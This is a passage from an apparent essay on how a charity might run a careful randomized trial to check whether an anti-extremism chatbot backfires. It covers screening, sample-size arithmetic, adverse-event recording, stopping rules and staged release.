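The charity also has to define the at-risk group in advance. Otherwise it could check dozens of groups until one looked harmed, or stop as soon as it found no harm. According to *Where to next for universal school‐based mental health interventions?*, about half of the negative outcomes in the best school studies came from subgroup analyses, which are especially prone to this problem.

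Need for closure is too loose a marker. A more direct one is agreeing, on several questions, that a particular movement's violence is justified. The survey could also ask about an invented movement, to identify people who agree with everything.

Suppose that 2% of an online panel is at risk, and that the questions correctly flag 90% of them but also flag 5% of everyone else. The flagged group would make up 6.7% of the panel, but only 27% of its members would be at risk. If the chatbot increased support for violence by 0.3 standard deviations among the at-risk members and affected nobody else, the average increase across the flagged group would be 0.08 standard deviations, and with a large enough sample the chatbot would pass.

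Researchers could reduce the number of people wrongly flagged by asking the questions again two weeks later and keeping only those flagged both times. If the errors in the two surveys were independent, 87% of the remaining group would be at risk. Real errors aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands a question once may misunderstand it again, but the second survey would still remove many people who had answered carelessly. Foulkes and colleagues recommend at least two measurements beforehand for a different reason, to show how much people's scores vary on their own.

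The charity could also test the chatbot on a second kind of at-risk person, such as someone who has friends in a violent movement but doesn't endorse its violence. If the chatbot had to pass with both kinds, and a harmless chatbot had a 90% chance of passing with each, it would have only an 81% chance of passing with both. Raising that to 90% would take about 2,600 people of each kind in each trial group, instead of 2,100.

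### Three comparisons

The charity randomly assigns people at risk to the chatbot or to one of three comparison groups. The first gets no message, and backfire is defined relative to this group. The second talks to the same AI model about something unrelated, such as cooking, to test whether any effect comes from the subject or just from spending ten minutes with a chatbot. The third sees a signpost, a short notice with the contact details of a service that helps people leave extremism.

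The signpost matters because the charity could offer it instead of the chatbot. Suppose support for violence averages 50 with no message, 50 after the unrelated chat, 48 after the chatbot and 46 after the signpost. The chatbot hasn't backfired, but the signpost, a notice that costs almost nothing, has reduced support more.

Even the group with no message has to answer questions about violence, which may affect them. *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* notes that repeated assessments, random assignment and waiting lists can all have unwanted effects. The charity could check whether repeated questioning has an effect by questioning some people only in the screening surveys and at the end of the trial.

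### How many people

The number of people needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (margin − true worsening)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, which gives a chatbot whose true harm equals the margin only a 2.5% chance of passing. The 1.28 gives a chatbot with the assumed true effect a 90% chance of passing. With a margin of 0.1, the answer depends heavily on that effect:

| True effect on support for violence | People per group |
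|---|---|
| Improves by 0.10 | 525 |
| Improves by 0.05 | 930 |
| None | 2,100 |
| Worsens by 0.05 | 8,400 |

A cautious charity would choose the trial's size by assuming that the chatbot has no effect. The chatbot group and the group with no message would then need 4,200 people in total. If 2% of a panel is at risk, the charity would have to screen about 210,000 people to find that many, even if its screening questions made no errors. All four groups would need 8,400 people and 420,000 screenings.

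Adjusting for people's earlier scores can reduce these sample sizes. If scores before and after correlate at .7, the adjustment removes about half of the unexplained variation, so 1,070 people per group would be enough. But everyone in this trial starts with a high score, and correlations tend to be lower when scores cover a narrow range, so the charity shouldn't count on the full reduction.

A trial of the chatbot on 3,500 ordinary adults would include too few sympathizers to rule out serious harm among them. If 2% were sympathizers, each of the two groups would have about 35. Before adjustment, the confidence interval for the chatbot's effect on sympathizers would extend about 0.47 standard deviations in each direction, or more than 9 points on the 100-point scale.

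Testing whether sympathizers respond differently from everyone else is harder still. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers two groups of equal size. If a treatment's effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the average effect and the difference between the groups are both 20, but estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times the sample. If the effects are 25 and 15, the difference is half the average, and estimating it with the same precision relative to its size takes 16 times the sample.

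If 2% of participants were at risk instead of half, detecting a difference between the groups as large as the average effect would take about 51 times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. The charity is therefore better off deliberately recruiting people at risk and testing the chatbot's effect on them directly, since that is the effect it needs to know.

### Why a careless trial looks safe

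Sloppy work can make a harmful treatment look harmless in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it usually makes it harder to show that a treatment is effective. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial may be impossible to interpret if it lacks what the agency calls assay sensitivity, the ability to detect real differences.

Suppose the chatbot increases support for violence by 0.15 standard deviations among people who read its replies, but half the participants click through without reading. The average increase across all participants is then only 0.075, which is inside the margin. Unreliable questions would shrink the measured effect further. The charity therefore needs to check how long people spent on each reply and use several questions about violence.

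The charity could also test its measures on a harmless subject by having participants read either a bossy or a gentle message about flossing at the end of the trial. If the bossy message didn't provoke more anger or a greater sense of threat than the gentle one, the charity would have reason to doubt that its questions could detect reactance to the chatbot.

### What to measure, and when

| Measure | Timing | Use |
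|---|---|---|
| State reactance: anger, negative thoughts and a sense of threat | Right after the conversation | Helps explain a bad result |
| Trust in the chatbot and in the charity | Right after, then at one month | Shows whether people might listen again |
| Support for violence | Twice before, then at one and six months | Main safety test, at one month |
| Willingness to seek help | Right after, then at six months | Possible benefit |
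| Later behaviour, such as public posts | Over six months, with permission | Check on what people report |

The charity shouldn't use reactance to decide whether the chatbot passes, because a chatbot that flatters extremists would provoke none. To measure help-seeking, the charity should record whether people contact a service, because people can easily say they might and then not do it.

Support for violence is the main outcome, but people may report it differently after the conversation even if it hasn't changed. Foulkes and colleagues discuss this possibility for school programmes, where pupils who learn about mental health may become more willing to admit to symptoms. A sympathizer who found the chatbot unexpectedly polite might admit to views he had hidden in the first survey. Another might hide his views after realizing what the charity wants. A separate research firm could run the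 later surveys without mentioning the chatbot, and data on behaviour would provide another check.

The six-month survey would show whether a harm lasts or takes time to appear. It can't rule out an effect that emerges over decades, as in the Cambridge-Somerville study, but a result that took that long would be useless for deciding whether to release a chatbot.

The analysis must include people who quit midway, or it could miss a backfire. Suppose 10% of the chatbot group leave the conversation in anger and their support for violence rises by one standard deviation, while support among the other 90% falls by 0.05 standard deviations. Average support across the whole group rises by 0.055, but an analysis of only those who finished would show a fall of 0.05.

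The charity should therefore pay people for answering the later surveys whether or not they finished the conversation. Some people will still not answer, but the charity could calculate how bad their reactions would have to be to change the verdict. If 10% of each group were missing and the rest showed no effect, the chatbot would still pass unless the missing people had worsened by more than about 0.4 standard deviations. The European Medicines Agency also wants researchers to compare how often and why people in each group stop treatment, since a difference may itself be a sign of harm.

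### Harms too rare to see

An average can't reveal an event as rare as an attempted attack. If each person has a chance *p* of attempting one, the chance of seeing no attempts among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut to surgeons who report operations without complications.

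If none of 2,000 people who used the chatbot went on to attempt violence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, 15,000 of ten million similar users would attempt violence. Lowering that upper limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 participants, none of whom attempted violence.

The figure of 15,000 is an upper limit, not the expected number. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such cautious limits can mislead people who later base decisions on them, and prefer to combine the new data with what is already known. Suppose earlier evidence, worth as much as data on 10,000 people, pointed to a rate of one in 10,000. After 2,000 more people with no event, the estimate would be one in 12,000, or about 830 among ten million users. For a new kind of chatbot, though, hardly any earlier evidence exists, so the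 estimate would mostly reflect the evaluators' guess.

If one person in 1,000 would make a violent threat without the chatbot, a trial would need about 31,000 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting that the chatbot had doubled the rate. Only monitoring after release could include that many people.

### Protecting the participants

University of Zurich researchers argued with Reddit users without their consent. The charity should get consent first, and tell people plainly that a chatbot may dispute their political beliefs and that some people may leave the conversation upset or more convinced than before. Foulkes and colleagues recommend a similar warning for school programmes, but accept that it may change who takes part. In this trial, the most suspicious people would probably refuse.

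Recruitment can do harm as well. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) lists feeling targeted or stigmatized among the harms that procedures borrowed from drug trials may miss. The charity could invite people with "strong political views" without calling them extremists, though that description would be true but incomplete. The charity would also hold a list of thousands of people who endorse violence, which the police might demand or a hacker might publish. It should store names separately from answers and delete the names after the last survey.

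A trained person should be able to step in during every conversation. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* describes a small study in which a facilitator attended each chatbot session and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. That would be hard with 2,100 people. Automated alerts need less staff time. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert, and a clinician reviewed them all. At that rate, about 170 people in the charity's chatbot group would trigger alerts, but the number could be much larger because the study excluded people at high risk.

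*Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* argues that researchers who promise "human oversight" should specify who is responsible, what they can see, when they act and what they have the power to change. For this trial, that includes deciding when to call the police. Windeler and Rice write that OpenAI didn't contact local police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, despite recommendations from its safety team. The charity should set this threshold before the trial and explain it to participants, even though some of them will then say less.

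### Recording harm and stopping early

Researchers have a poor record of looking for harm from psychological treatment. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* examined 91 publicly funded British trials and found that researchers often failed to specify, record or report adverse events, meaning bad things that happen to participants whether or not the treatment caused them. Studies of digital treatments have the same problem. Only 12 of the 37 studies in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* described how they assessed adverse events, and no study in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* defined what would count as one.

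The charity should write its own list of adverse events. *Mindfulness-based crisis interventions (MBCI) for psychosis within acute inpatient psychiatric settings* describes a trial that added self-harm, absconding and assault to the standard medical events, and had an independent chair review whether the trial might have caused any of them. For an extremism chatbot, the list might include threats, new contact with a violent group, a break with family and severe distress.

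Staff must record these events in every group, because the rate in the treated group can look alarming on its own. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 37% of people who used an AI therapy app reported an adverse event, as did 38% of the control group.

An independent committee should watch the results and have the power to stop the trial. The organizers of a Japanese trial of online therapy for social anxiety decided against such a committee, partly because they considered the treatment low-risk (*Translated and culturally adapted internet-delivered cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*). The charity could hardly call its own trial low-risk, because its messages might backfire.

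Stopping rules have to balance the risk of stopping a trial because of a chance result against the risk of continuing one that is harming people. If the committee checked the data five times and stopped whenever the usual test showed significant harm or benefit, a chatbot with no effect would have about a 14% chance of triggering a stop. The committee therefore needs a stricter threshold at each check. But it shouldn't wait for statistical proof after serious events. Suppose three participants made credible threats, and all three were in the chatbot group. If the trial had one other group of the same size, chance alone would produce that split one time in eight. That is weak evidence of harm, but a good reason to pause the trial and read the conversations.

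### Releasing the chatbot in stages

A chatbot that passes could still do harm that the trial was too small or too short to detect. The charity should therefore release it gradually and show only the signpost to a randomly chosen comparison group for the first six months. Nobody in that group would lose a treatment known to work, and they could use the chatbot later.

Suppose the first stage reaches 100,000 eligible users, of whom 80,000 get the chatbot and 20,000 the signpost. If one in 1,000 would make a violent threat anyway, the charity would expect 80 such people in the chatbot group and 20 in the signpost group. If the chatbot doubled the rate, the charity would expect 160 in the chatbot group, and the comparison would have about a 95% chance of detecting the increase. This works only if the charity can detect threats equally well in both groups. If it looked for them in chatbot conversations,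 it would find more among chatbot users simply because they had written more.

Who gets the chatbot first also matters. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser representing the Christchurch Call, told Reuters that he hoped to roll out the ThroughLine tool for moderators of gaming forums and for parents and caregivers. These users could catch mistakes at little risk to themselves, but their reactions wouldn't show how a sympathizer would respond.

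The held-back group would also help the charity test updates. A new model or rewritten instructions could change how the chatbot argues, and the charity couldn't screen another 210,000 people each time. It could instead give each new version to a small share of users first, and compare them with people still using the old version and with the held-back group.

### Is such a trial feasible?

Critics could say this protocol is unrealistic. Few charities can screen hundreds of thousands of people, committed extremists rarely join survey panels, and those who might attack someone are too rare for any trial to study. People with extremist views are already talking to general-purpose chatbots, and demanding perfect evidence could keep a helpful tool from them for years.

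If each screening survey cost a dollar, finding 4,200 sympathizers would cost about $210,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, even if a small charity couldn't. Costello and colleagues recruited 2,190 conspiracy believers for their 2024 experiments, though conspiracy believers are much easier to find than people who endorse violence.

Committed members are harder to test, but a small trial can still rule out severe harm. If the chatbot had no effect, a trial with 100 members per group, recruited with the help of exit programmes, would give the charity a 90% chance of excluding a worsening of about 0.46 standard deviations. That margin is far too wide for this result alone to justify a general release. But if the chatbot passed both the strict test among sympathizers and the looser one among members, large harm to members would be less likely.

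People in contact with an exit programme may already have doubts, so they are only a proxy for members who want to stay. The charity could compare mild sympathizers, strong sympathizers and members to see whether results get steadily worse with commitment. If they do, it should keep the chatbot away from the most committed people and refer them to human workers instead. If they don't, there would be less doubt about how the chatbot affects committed members, but its effect on people who refuse every survey and have no wish to leave would still be uncertain.

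Foulkes and colleagues face a similar dilemma over school programmes, and conclude that researchers should run new trials only when earlier studies give reason to expect a benefit. The debunking experiments arguably give such a reason for false beliefs, but they don't give one for support for violence, which the conversations about Charlie Kirk's death left unchanged. The charity should therefore start with a small, closely supervised pilot before recruiting thousands of people at risk.
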